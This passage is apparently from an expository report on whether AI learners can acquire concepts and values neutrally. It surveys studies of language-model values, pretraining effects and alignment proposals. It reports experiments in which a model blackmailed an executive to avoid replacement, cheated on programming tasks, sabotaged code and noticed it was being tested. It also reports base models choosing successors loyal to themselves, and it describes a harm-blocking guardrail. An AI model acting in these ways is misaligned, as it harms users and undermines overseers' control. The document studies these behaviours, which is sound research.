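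The evidence that people choose categories this way is weak. Seventy participants explored how the temperature, colour and weight of some flasks affected one another. At each step they could read the results on a scale with two, four or eight levels, and finer scales gave noisier readings. They chose four levels 43 per cent of the time, eight levels 38 per cent and two levels 19 per cent. Representational empowerment predicted these choices better than its rivals in the main analysis. But when Dai and colleagues tried 12 sets of assumptions about what participants had learned along the way, the typical improvement was close to zero.

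Simulated agents gave clearer results. When the middle scale was best, agents that used the measure to choose their scale scored 0.70 out of 1 for recovering the causes in new tasks. Agents that chose the scale expected to reduce their uncertainty most scored 0.43, and agents that chose at random scored 0.38. When the coarsest scale was best, agents using the measure still chose the finest 91 per cent of the time and scored only 0.14.

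In a third experiment, a language model invented categories and actions for two simple grid-based games. The program tested each invention on practice goals and kept those that made enough additional goals achievable. For example, it kept a general routine for getting a key before moving on and discarded one for picking up an object at a particular square. In new levels of the two games, it succeeded 47 and 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 and 6 per cent for a version that kept every reliable invention. The program therefore benefited from discarding distinctions before it was given its later tasks.

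The program failed when the practice goals were too narrow. One new level required the player to put certain objects next to others. Every practice goal had concerned a single object or the player itself, so the program could not adopt the category "next to" even when the language model proposed it, and no method reached 15 per cent on that level. The program could choose its categories before it knew the task, but only by relying on a guess about what kinds of goals would come up, which the language model supplied in this experiment.

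## Language models and evaluative concepts

The language model in that last experiment could guess which goals might come up because it had learned from text written by people with goals. Such models are a hard case for the debate about neutrality because most of their training involves no reward, but they learn almost entirely from what people thought worth writing down.

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Post-training turns this base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model continues to learn next-token prediction, but on example answers. Preference optimisation makes answers people preferred more probable than answers they rejected. Developers may also use reinforcement learning, often with rewards from a reward model, a second network that learns to score answers as people would.

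Pretraining has a neutral training signal. The model has no goals that affect which text it is trained on, but the writers chose their subjects and the developers chose which text to keep. Those people's values can also shape the model's categories. Suppose a story describes how a teacher treats a late pupil, and the next word is either "strict" or "cruel". A model that can't tell which word fits gives each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A model that gives the right word a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Prediction alone pushes the model towards a distinction that people draw because they care how children are treated.

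### Can a learner without values use the word "cruel"?

Philosophers call "cruel" a thick concept because calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it, whereas a thin concept such as "wrong" is used mainly to condemn. On one theory, the two parts can be separated, so that "cruel" means a certain kind of harmful treatment, plus disapproval. If so, a learner could master the description without sharing the disapproval.

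John McDowell argued against this theory in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), using what is now called the disentangling argument. A beating can be cruel, but so can a joke, a silence or a present chosen to humiliate someone. A dentist may cause more pain than any of these without being cruel. Perhaps the cruel acts have nothing in common except how they look to someone with a certain evaluative outlook, such as a concern about suffering and humiliation. If so, an outsider who knew only neutral descriptions of past cases couldn't tell whether "cruel" applied to a new one.

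Bernard Williams discussed a similar argument in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He thought an anthropologist could learn to use a community's evaluative concept without sharing the community's values, but only by imaginatively grasping the point of the concept for people who do share them.

Language models seem to extend evaluative concepts to new cases. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic, and found patterns in its internal activity that correspond to emotion words. In one test, a cheerful user reported taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol and asked for more. The pattern for "terrified" was stronger at the higher, dangerous dose. "Terrifying" is a simpler concept than "cruel", but the model had to recognise what was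 bad for the person when only the dose changed.

One interpretation is that such models refute the disentangling argument. If a model with no outlook can apply "cruel" correctly to new cases, the cases must share a pattern that a learner can pick up without an outlook. Nobody may be able to state the pattern, but a network with billions of parameters can learn such patterns.

McDowell's defenders could reply that the model borrows the outlook from its training text, which includes not only neutral descriptions but also victims' complaints, apologies, and arguments about whether a joke went too far. The model would then resemble Williams's anthropologist. A third possibility is that the model has acquired the outlook and itself disapproves of cruelty.

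All three interpretations predict that the model will use the word well, so its success doesn't show which is right. A better test would be to remove evaluative words and reactions from the training text, teach the model "cruel" from neutrally described examples, and test it on new ones. Success would count against the disentangling argument. If the model failed where an ordinary model succeeded, that would suggest that the ordinary model relies on the outlook expressed in its training text. The filtering would be difficult, because even a writer's choice of which details to mention can reveal an attitude.

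Even if the disentangling argument is sound, it has limited consequences for neutrality. It would show that a model must represent an evaluative outlook to predict how people use "cruel", but that outlook could be theirs rather than the model's own.

### Representing, simulating and being governed by values

A novelist can know what a cruel man would say, write his dialogue convincingly and be kind to everyone. We can draw similar distinctions for language models:

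- A model represents values if its internal states carry information about what someone cares about.
- It simulates a character with values if it produces what that character would say or do, and would produce something else for a different character.
- Values govern its conduct if they guide what it does across many situations, including when an instruction or a different role pulls the other way.

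Simulation can have real effects. If a model writes a threatening email in character and a program sends it, the recipient has been threatened. Simulating values therefore differs from being governed by them mostly in how stable the values are.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares the values language models express by default with those they express when told, for example, that they value excitement and novelty. The researchers used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory and 26,334 questions from real conversations. For each value, they took the model's average internal activity during answers that expressed the value and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. This gave them a value vector that they could add to the model's activity while it answered new questions.

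They made one set of vectors from default answers and another from instructed answers. The two sets overlapped, so they also tested what was left of each vector after removing the part it shared with the other. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average increases in the expression of the target value, across five languages, were:

| Vector added | Multiple-choice questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free answers (10-point scale) |
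|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Instructed | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Default, without the shared part | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Instructed, without the shared part | 1.62 | 0.52 |

The shared part accounts for much of the effect, so the model uses some of the same mechanisms whether it expresses a value by default or on instruction. The instructed vectors also seem to contain something that makes the model follow instructions. When Han and colleagues added the average difference between the two sets of vectors, the model expressed a value more strongly if told to hold it and less strongly if told not to.

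The advantage of the instructed vectors nearly disappears in free answers, so it may depend on the questionnaire format. These tests also measure what a model writes about values, and a model only simulating a character could produce the same answers.

### Values from pretraining text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a base model, which has learned only to predict text, has tendencies of its own before post-training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the pretraining text contained about AI. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For two others, they added synthetic articles, stories and textbook chapters in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. These additions made up about 1 per cent of the text.

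They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The base models chose the misaligned action, the one their developers would not want, at these rates:

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions without them |
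|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Every model was trained only on prediction, so a neutral training signal can still produce a model with evaluative tendencies. The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and they also changed answers about situations the documents were not written to cover.

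These results are mainly evidence about simulation. Tice and colleagues describe the questions as a measure of how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. A model trained on many stories about trustworthy assistants will predict trustworthy behaviour, but choosing between two written options is easier than behaving well throughout a long task when there is an incentive not to. They also could not afford to repeat the training runs to measure chance variation.

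The effect lasted through post-training. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI also did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, a model that represents bad conduct in detail may be less likely to behave badly after post-training.

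### Reward models that prefer love or freedom

A reward model is meant to represent the preferences of the people whose judgements it learned from. Developers usually build it from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the choice of language model affects its scores. They describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

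The researchers tested ten leading reward models with 54 prompts, scoring every word or word part in each model's vocabulary. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than models built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

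Christian and colleagues also describe the difference between two language models as a reward. If one model gives a word probability p₁ and another gives it p₂, the implicit reward for moving from the first to the second is, up to a constant and a scale factor:

reward = log (p₂ / p₁)

A word whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 gets a reward of 1.39, and one whose probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1 gets −1.39. This is a useful way to compare two models, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons of a Gemma model with a Llama model. These scores don't show that either model was pursuing a reward, because almost any difference between two models can be described this way, just as a robot turning in circles can be described as maximising some reward.

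To see whether more training removes the bias, the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap between models built on Llama and those built on Gemma narrowed, but offsetting it took about 100,000 human comparisons. Even then, a similar gap remained between models built on Alibaba's Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma.

One-word answers are a crude measure of values. A base model may give "Love" a high probability only because people often write it after such questions, in which case the probability represents a fact about writers. But when developers build a reward model from that base model, this fact starts to influence which answers earn reward. A representation of other people's preferences can thus become part of the standard used to train an assistant.

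### Does post-training install values or select them?

Post-training could install a value that the base model had no tendency to express. It could also select one of the many outlooks the model can already simulate and make it the default.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models through post-training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration, and used another language model to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers early, and in different directions depending on the dataset. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, a small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. This probability was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a set of synthetic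 instructions, it became more supportive of immigration.

Preference optimisation with a standard dataset usually changed much less, although one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets express nearly the same values, so training on them does little to change the model's position. When they built a dataset in which the values differed, preference optimisation could change it.

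The speed of these changes is consistent with selection, because a base model trained on both sides of an argument can already produce either. But speed alone is weak evidence, since a network might also learn a new answer quickly.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as US Democrats and Republicans, disagreed, and trained three base models on 11 mixtures of the groups' answers. On questions that the training covered, the models favoured the group whose answers were more common in the mixture, and did so even more strongly than the mixture did. They also moved towards that group on questions that the training did not cover. This is probably because the base models had already learned which opinions go together, so training on a few of a group's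 answers brought out others.

Some training methods depend on what the model already does. GRPO, a type of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average reward. If every answer is the same, there is nothing to reinforce. If a model gives the desired answer only 1 per cent of the time, the chance that it doesn't appear in eight samples is 0.99⁸, or about 92 per cent, so the model usually learns nothing. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limit, because it supplies the answer.

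Liu and colleagues found a corresponding difference when they tried to remove preferences. They started with 11 Llama models that ranged from almost always giving the Republican majority's answer to almost always giving the Democratic one. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture of both groups' answers brought every model back to equal agreement with the two groups. With DPO, a form of preference optimisation, the most extreme models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to get there. Some training sequences that included GRPO didn't produce equal agreement with any mixture.

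Assistants also seem to get much of their character from pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a model's default persona to a direction in its internal activity. This direction appears to encode features of the assistant and the character types it draws on. Certain prompts push the model away from this persona, and some ordinary conversations do so gradually. Selecting a character in post-training therefore doesn't ensure that the model will behave like that character.

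### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which they called emergent misalignment. Sofroniew and colleagues describe a related result by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage work, including the research project's own code. These results suggest that a model's values are not a list of independent entries, since training on one kind of bad behaviour also changed others.

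Training may select for a network that simulates a badly behaved character, because that may be the easiest way to fit many examples of bad behaviour. Such a character would behave badly elsewhere too, which would explain why the network's conduct changes so broadly. This remains a hypothesis, because we can't tell from the changes in conduct which internal change caused them.

Tice and colleagues also found that pretraining on stories about aligned AI did not protect a model from emergent misalignment. The effect of these stories did, however, survive further training on harmless material.

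### Emotion concepts that change what a model does

To find the pattern for an emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels it. They averaged the network's activity across these stories and subtracted the average for all 171 emotions they studied. They could then add the pattern to the network's activity or subtract it, as Han and colleagues could with their value vectors.

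The researchers varied the strength of these patterns while the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. In the scenario, the assistant learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without intervention, the model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern, it did so in 72 per cent. When they weakened that pattern or strengthened "calm", it never did. The experiment used an earlier version of the model because the final version too often recognised it was being tested.

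The "desperate" pattern had a similar effect on programming tasks that the model could complete only by cheating. The model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers weakened the pattern and about 70 per cent of the time when they strengthened it. In some runs, it cheated without any sign of desperation in its text.

These representations clearly influence conduct, but not simply by marking things as good or bad, since strengthening either the "happy" or the "sad" representation reduced blackmail. The model uses the same representations for users and fictional characters as for the assistant, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that corresponds to a mood. The model may be simulating a desperate character, but that character's desperation still affects what the model does within the scenario.

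Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross object in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) that even this term goes too far. They argue that emotions have two main functions, interpreting a situation and reorganising how the mind responds to it. When a person is frightened, for example, their attention narrows and their decisions speed up. In Goldenberg and Gross's view, Claude has learned to represent emotion concepts, but nothing in it is reorganised in this way.

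Goldenberg and Gross rely partly on the fact that the network performs a fixed sequence of computations for each token. This makes faster decisions unlikely at this level, but attention could still narrow, because how much such a network uses each earlier word depends on the text. Researchers could test for this by measuring whether the "desperate" pattern makes the network use fewer parts of its input.

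Neither position implies that evaluation had to come first in the model. The network apparently learned most of these concepts in pretraining, because a character's emotions help predict what the character will do. The concepts then came to influence the assistant's choices. This reverses de Sousa's order, in which emotion selects what reason will consider, although the people who wrote the text had emotions before the model learned about them.

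### Values from the start or values added later

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should teach models values from the first token of training. They compare current post-training to a coating that users can strip away with clever prompts. They expect knowledge and values to be much harder to separate if a model learns them together.

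They propose rewriting the pretraining text as the experience of a single "I". The model would read an account by someone reading *Moby Dick* instead of the bare text. It would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land, and take part in conversations as a student or friend. The material would progress from simple to complex, with definitions of honesty coming before difficult ethical dilemmas. Existing assistants could do the rewriting and pass on their values in the process.

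Aydin and colleagues report no experiments, but other studies bear on some of their claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text can shape an assistant's later choices | Tice and colleagues found this in two-option questions |
| Models can pass on values through the text they write | Liu and colleagues found that models learned group preferences from another model's answers, even without opinion questions |
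| Teaching values from the first token works better than adding them late | Tice and colleagues found only a small difference after post-training |
| A consistent "I" ties knowledge to values | a proposal |
| Ordering the text from simple to complex strengthens values | a proposal |

The finding about timing supports adding values later. Post-trained models made misaligned choices 13.2 per cent of the time when the documents about aligned AI were spread throughout pretraining, and 15.2 per cent when the documents appeared only in the last 1 per cent of base-model training, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Developers can repeat a late stage with little computing, whereas each full run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip. But the late documents were still pretraining text, so the result doesn't show that post-training alone is enough. Tice and colleagues also didn't try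 the first-person rewriting that Aydin and colleagues propose.

Another risk is that the "I" would become just another character. A network trained on a trillion words of one narrator's experience would certainly be good at predicting that narrator. The proposal mainly has to establish whether the narrator's values would govern the network's conduct when a user asked for a different character.

Aydin and colleagues accept that a model raised this way might not adapt easily to very different objectives, and question whether that flexibility is worth having if a cunning prompt can exploit it. In this report's terms, they would give up replaceable goals for safety. That would be a good exchange if the developers chose the right values, but if they made a mistake, or if the assistant that rewrote the text passed on a preference nobody noticed, the close connection between knowledge and values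 would make the error harder to correct.

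## What alignment proposals assume about separating knowledge from values

Aydin and colleagues want developers to deliberately tie an AI's values to its knowledge. Many alignment researchers would instead let a system learn about the world first, so that people can add, check and correct its goals separately. Some also think human values work this way. Beren Millidge, who had earlier co-written the comparison of active inference and control as inference, argued for this view in a 2023 essay, and Jan Kulveit disagreed in a comment on it.

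### The exchange between Millidge and Kulveit

In Millidge's account, the cortex learns a world model by predicting sensory input, much as a language model learns from text. Another system, which learns from reward, then gives some of the model's concepts a positive or negative valence. Most of the concepts people call values come from their culture. For example, a child learns what adults mean by "fair" while learning the language, and praise and blame then make her want fairness.

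Kulveit objected that this world model isn't independent of values, because reward steers what it learns. An earlier theory of his, described in Turchin and Denkenberger's survey of writing on human values, *Literature Review*, applies active inference to a mind made up of many subsystems, each tracking something such as hunger or social status. He concluded that in such a mind it is "hardly possible to disentangle" beliefs from motivations.

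Millidge replied that the world model learns mostly by prediction, which makes it somewhat independent of any particular goal. But he granted that people keep learning throughout their lives, and their goals affect what they do and attend to, and so what data they learn from.

The two positions are close. Millidge defends a neutral training signal but concedes that people's data are not neutral, and Kulveit's point about steering could be true even if the loss never included reward. The remaining dispute is whether non-neutral data lead to different concepts or only to learning the same concepts sooner.

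### Babies and faces

Another commenter suggested that much of evolution's influence on people works through what they pay attention to. Babies, for example, stare at faces long before recognising them is useful, because a detailed model of other people will be valuable later. Millidge answered that this bias mainly speeds up learning and makes up for a baby's limited data. He thought a system trained only to predict would learn about faces anyway.

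Whether he is right depends on how much the learner can store. Suppose a baby has room to learn only one distinction, either between two faces or between two wallpapers. Telling the faces apart lowers her prediction loss by 0.5 whenever she is looking at a face, and telling the wallpapers apart lowers it by 0.05 on average. If faces make up 2 per cent of what she sees, telling them apart lowers her loss by only 0.01 on average, so she will learn the wallpapers. If she seeks out faces until they make up 20 per cent, it lowers her loss by 0.1, so she will learn the faces. Her attention has then changed her categories, although she learned by prediction alone.

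A learner with enough capacity for both distinctions learns both in either case, as Millidge expects. The difference between Zholus and colleagues' small and large robot models fits this pattern. Attention should therefore affect the categories of a large system with plenty of data less than it affects a baby's. It still matters for anything the learner never observes.

The same commenter described how goals can be implicit in knowledge. Someone may keep choosing a familiar option, without considering the alternatives, because their model of it is much better. Millidge agreed that people often act without evaluating their options, for example out of habit. Similarly, a household robot that has spent years fetching food might look for everything in the kitchen, even after its owner deletes the reward for food.

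### Natural abstractions

Millidge's reply about faces relies on alignment researcher John Wentworth's idea of natural abstractions, which are concepts that many different learners would arrive at because of how the world is organised. A kettle of water contains an enormous number of molecules, but almost none of the detail about them matters a short distance away, so someone who wants to predict whether the water will burn them needs little more than its temperature. Learners with different goals should therefore all find temperature useful, and the hypothesis is that the same is true of many everyday concepts, such as trees and people.

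Letcher and colleagues extracted nearly identical models from two agents with different goals for a car, which is some evidence for this hypothesis. But that environment was small, and its variables depended closely on one another. When variables are unrelated, as light and food were in the first version of the building with lit and dark rooms, a learner with one goal can ignore the variables that don't affect that goal. The hypothesis is more plausible for a learner that has to predict many things about its surroundings than for one that can succeed by predicting a single reward.

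For alignment, an AI has to find the concepts people use to express what they care about, as well as concepts such as trees and temperature. Millidge thinks that values themselves are natural abstractions for anyone trying to predict people, because people constantly discuss values, act on them and judge one another by them. He expects larger models to learn these concepts more precisely. Language models already use many evaluative concepts well, which supports his view. One commenter replied that a more powerful system might predict human behaviour using abstractions unlike human values and possibly incomprehensible to people. A chess program can predict that a player will lose without using the concept of a "bad bishop", which human players rely on.

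This objection is hard to test on today's models, because they learn from text that already contains human concepts. But even if all capable learners had the concept of fairness, they wouldn't necessarily all want to be fair. At most, natural abstractions ensure that the right concept is available when someone tries to attach a goal to it.

### Byrnes on how desire affects belief

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, proposes that the mind separates prediction from valuation, and he explains why people's beliefs are biased anyway. In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), he describes a predictive world model, which he calls the Thought Generator, that produces thoughts, including possible plans. Another part of the brain gives each thought a valence. Thoughts with positive valence stay and can lead to action, while the brain discards those with negative valence and tries others.

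The world model learns from errors in predicting sensory input, not from reward. Byrnes points out that nobody spends all day reopening an empty wallet, expecting it to be full of cash. Seeing that the wallet is empty changes a person's model, however much they wanted the money.

However, valence also controls where people look and what they think about, so it can influence belief indirectly. Byrnes imagines someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. They can't just decide to believe it, but they can search for news about violent socialists and read the first 50 stories. Ordinary learning from those stories then shifts their world model toward the belief.

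A good enough model should correct for this bias by taking the search into account. It will then predict violent stories after a search for violent stories, and learn little from them about socialists in general. In Byrnes's example, the person doesn't make this correction because they avoid thinking about what they are doing. The bias therefore depends on control over attention as well as over the data. If a robot followed a fixed tour and trained on everything its camera saw, its desires would control neither.

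Byrnes uses the same mechanism to explain why it is easier to think of ways to succeed than ways to fail. He assumes that the valences of the parts of a thought roughly add up. Someone who wants to open a coconut keeps the open coconut in mind while looking for a method. If that thought has a valence of 5 and a tedious step has −1, the total is 4 and they carry on. Someone looking for flaws in their own design has to keep its failure in mind. If the thought of failure has a valence of −5 and an interesting idea about how the design might fail has 1, the total is −4 and they soon stop.

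Anxiety seems to be a counterexample, since a parent whose child is late may imagine one disaster after another. Byrnes agrees that it is one and attributes it to involuntary attention, which valence doesn't control. Anxiety forces the parent's thoughts back to the same subject even though each thought is unpleasant, just as a severe itch makes it hard to think about anything else.

He also thinks that reinforcement learning can teach people to check what they would rather not know. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they soon get wet if they are wrong. Beliefs about politics rarely have such direct consequences for the person who holds them. If he is right, more contact with reward can sometimes make a world model more accurate, contrary to the assumption that values only distort knowledge.

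### Valence as one of the senses

Byrnes describes another way values can affect beliefs, through categories. He argues that the world model receives valence (how good or bad something feels) as an input, as it does hunger or pain, and learns to predict it. The brain can therefore group things partly by their valence. This matters little for the concept "bird", which includes birds a person likes and birds they don't, but it matters a lot for "contamination" or "pest". A person who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may not see Scientology as a religion.

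So a learner can have a neutral training signal without having neutral categories, even if it observes everything. Its loss measures only prediction errors, but one of the things it predicts is its own evaluation. Ha and Schmidhuber's memory network similarly had to predict whether the agent would die.

An engineer could remove this route by leaving valence out of an artificial system's inputs, but the system might then be worse at predicting its own behaviour, which depends on valence. Byrnes expects future AI to share the human biases in some form, though he suggests this may not matter very much.

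### Attaching a value to the right concept

If a system learns a world model before it acquires values, those values must then be connected to the right part of the model. Millidge considers this the most uncertain step in alignment. He expects large models to learn good concepts of human values by default, but thinks researchers don't yet know how reliably reinforcement learning can make a system care about a chosen concept. His evidence that this is possible is that people care deeply about abstract ideas such as justice, even though evolution could not have built a specific reward for them.

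Anna, the household robot's owner, could face a simple version of this problem. She wants the robot to please her, so she presses a button whenever she is pleased, and a reward model learns to predict when she will press it. The robot's world model already distinguishes "Anna is pleased" from "Anna is smiling", but the two differ only 20 times over 1,000 evenings. If Anna sometimes forgets to press the button, the record may not show whether the reward is for pleasing her or for making her smile.

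The difference matters once the robot starts to plan. Suppose fetching milk has a 0.7 chance of pleasing her and a 0.7 chance of making her smile, while for playing videos of laughing babies the chances are 0.3 and 0.95. A robot whose reward is attached to her smiling plays the videos, even though its world model is accurate and includes the concept of her being pleased.

Observing what people do doesn't solve this either. Turchin and Denkenberger report a result by the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong that behaviour alone can't separate a person's reward from the way they plan. If Anna walks to the cellar, she may want to be there and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want to avoid it and be perfectly bad at doing so. Both descriptions predict the same walk. Armstrong concludes that an observer needs assumptions beyond the behaviour, and suggests treating expressed regret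 as evidence of what people really wanted. Turchin and Denkenberger object that someone might regret every choice they make, in which case their regret would reveal nothing.

Researchers also disagree about where values are located. Byrnes thinks the value function lies outside the world model, in a different part of the brain. The world model may learn to represent the value function, as it may learn anything else about the person, but a young child's model probably doesn't. Wentworth has proposed instead that a person's world model estimates their values, using reward as evidence. On his view, someone disappointed by a long-awaited holiday has learned a fact about what they value.

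Byrnes's version makes replaceable goals easier to understand, because someone could in principle change the value function without changing the model. It also explains how people can be wrong about what they want. Wentworth's version explains why people investigate their own values as if there were something to discover, but it raises the question of what happens if no variable in the world model fits the description. This matters for alignment because an AI's honest report of its goals might describe only its model of them, which could differ from the mechanism that drives its choices.

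### What happens when concepts change

Even a value attached to the right concept can become detached from it if the system keeps learning. Millidge pictures concepts as points in a space where related concepts are close together. A reward model learns to score these points and gives similar scores to nearby ones. He uses this to explain how propaganda works: repeatedly mentioning two things together moves their concepts closer, so the valence of one spreads to the other.

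Suppose the robot's concepts each have two coordinates, and its reward model multiplies the first coordinate by 10. "Tidy room" is at (0.9, 0.1) and scores 9, while "empty room" is at (0.2, 0.8) and scores 2. Anna then goes away for a month, during which tidy rooms are nearly always empty. Further training moves "empty room" to (0.7, 0.4), where it scores 7. The robot now places a high value on empty rooms, although nobody has changed its reward model.

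Engineers can prevent this by freezing the part of the network that forms concepts, as Assran and colleagues did with their video encoder before training the rest, but that part then can't form better concepts. Engineers could also retrain the reward model after every change, but someone would have to notice the change and supply new examples.

More drastic learning can replace an agent's concepts altogether, and its goal may then refer to things that its better model doesn't contain. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He proposed translating between the old states and the new ones so that the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible.

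Here is a simplified version. The robot's old model has only "food", with a reward of 10, and "not food", with a reward of 0. Things it calls food are gone by the next day 70 per cent of the time, and other things 10 per cent of the time. Its new model distinguishes several kinds of fruit:

| New category | Gone by the next day | Closest match in the old model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh fruit | 80% | all food | 10 |
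| Bruised fruit | 40% | half food, half not food | 5 |
| Plastic fruit | 10% | not food | 0 |

The robot gets these sensible results without being told about plastic fruit. But the method preserves what the old category predicted, which may not be what the owner wanted. For example, the robot would treat a birthday cake in a sealed tin as worthless, because the cake also stays where it is until Saturday.

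Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, doesn't rule out such problems being fundamental. Bostrom allowed that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations. A robot with no concept of ownership can't have the goal of returning lost property to its owner. So the thesis is compatible with a close connection between what an agent understands and what it can want. It also leaves open whether a particular goal will survive as the agent becomes more intelligent, because it is only about which combinations of goal and intelligence are possible.

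### Does new understanding bring new values?

A mind that has large effects on the world must understand a great deal, and it has to gain most of that understanding at some point, which changes the mind. In *Does Novel Understanding Imply Novel Agency / Values?* (2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asks whether the mind's values must change too.

One reason to expect this is that applying old values to new concepts often requires further decisions. Before people understood that animals could feel pain, a value such as "don't be cruel" might have seemed to concern only people. Someone who learns about animal pain has to decide whether the value extends to animals, and the old concept may not settle the question. The robot faces a smaller version of the same problem with the bruised fruit.

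Learning also requires its own goals. A scientist who wants to cure a disease first has to find some questions interesting and some results suspicious. She develops these preferences because they help her find the cure, but she may keep them afterward, and many scientists come to care about a subject for its own sake. A system that learns by setting itself subgoals could likewise end up with preferences that nobody intended.

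Most learning, however, seems to leave values unchanged. Someone who learns a shorter route to work doesn't start to value the road. When new facts change what a person does, their deeper values can explain the change. A parent who stops giving a child a medicine after learning that it is harmful still cares about the child as much as before. Conversely, the rats with the salt lever changed their motivation while their knowledge of the lever stayed the same.

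Engineers might also address this by expressing the goal in a form that allows for better concepts. Anna could tell the robot to fetch what she would call food if she knew what it knows, rather than what it currently calls food. The goal would then depend less on the robot's present categories but more on its model of Anna, so the attachment problem would return for the concept of what she would say.

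These considerations count against the claim that new understanding always brings new values, but they don't show that a system's values will stay fixed by default. The risk that they will change seems greatest when learning alters the concepts used to express the goal, and smaller when it adds facts about those concepts without changing them.

### Designs that rely on separation

An early design by Bill Hibbard divides an AI into two levels. As Turchin and Denkenberger describe it, one level builds a model of the world that includes people and how they react. The other uses the modelled people to rate possible futures from 0 to 1. The AI therefore has no list of values of its own, and a better model of people automatically improves the ratings. Turchin and Denkenberger also report Can Eren Sezener's objection that what the modelled people say they value may differ from what they actually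 value.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a more detailed architecture in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the current state of the world. A world model, which learns mainly by self-supervised prediction, predicts the states that possible actions would lead to. A cost module scores the predicted states, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest total cost.

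The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. Engineers build in the intrinsic cost, which doesn't learn and acts like pain or hunger. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost, much as a value function predicts future reward. LeCun kept the intrinsic cost fixed so that the agent could not drift towards bad behaviour by changing its own drives.

That protection has a limit, because the intrinsic cost takes its input from the other modules. If it assigns a high cost to whatever the model represents as "injured person", a change in that representation can change what the function responds to, even though its code stays fixed. LeCun's architecture also contains a configurator, which adjusts the other modules to the task and can direct perception and the world model towards details relevant to the current goal. The categories the agent uses at any moment are therefore,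 by design, not neutral, even if the goal never enters the world model's loss.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes an AI that does not pursue goals in the world. This Scientist AI consists of a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that answers questions using those theories. Both track uncertainty. The system is meant to represent values without being governed by them. Yoshua Bengio, who launched the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea, compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

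One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, and blocks it if the probability is too high. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent and two theories fit the evidence. Under the first, which has a probability of 0.9, the chance of harm is 0.001. Under the second, which has a probability of 0.1, it is 0.2. The average chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.021, so the guardrail blocks the action, even though the chance of harm is below the limit under the more probable theory.

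The guardrail needs a concept of harm that matches what people mean by the word, and people have to choose the limit. Values therefore shape the question and the limit, but the answer is supposed to be factual. Jeffrey proposed the same division of labour for scientists.

The designs need different kinds of neutrality:

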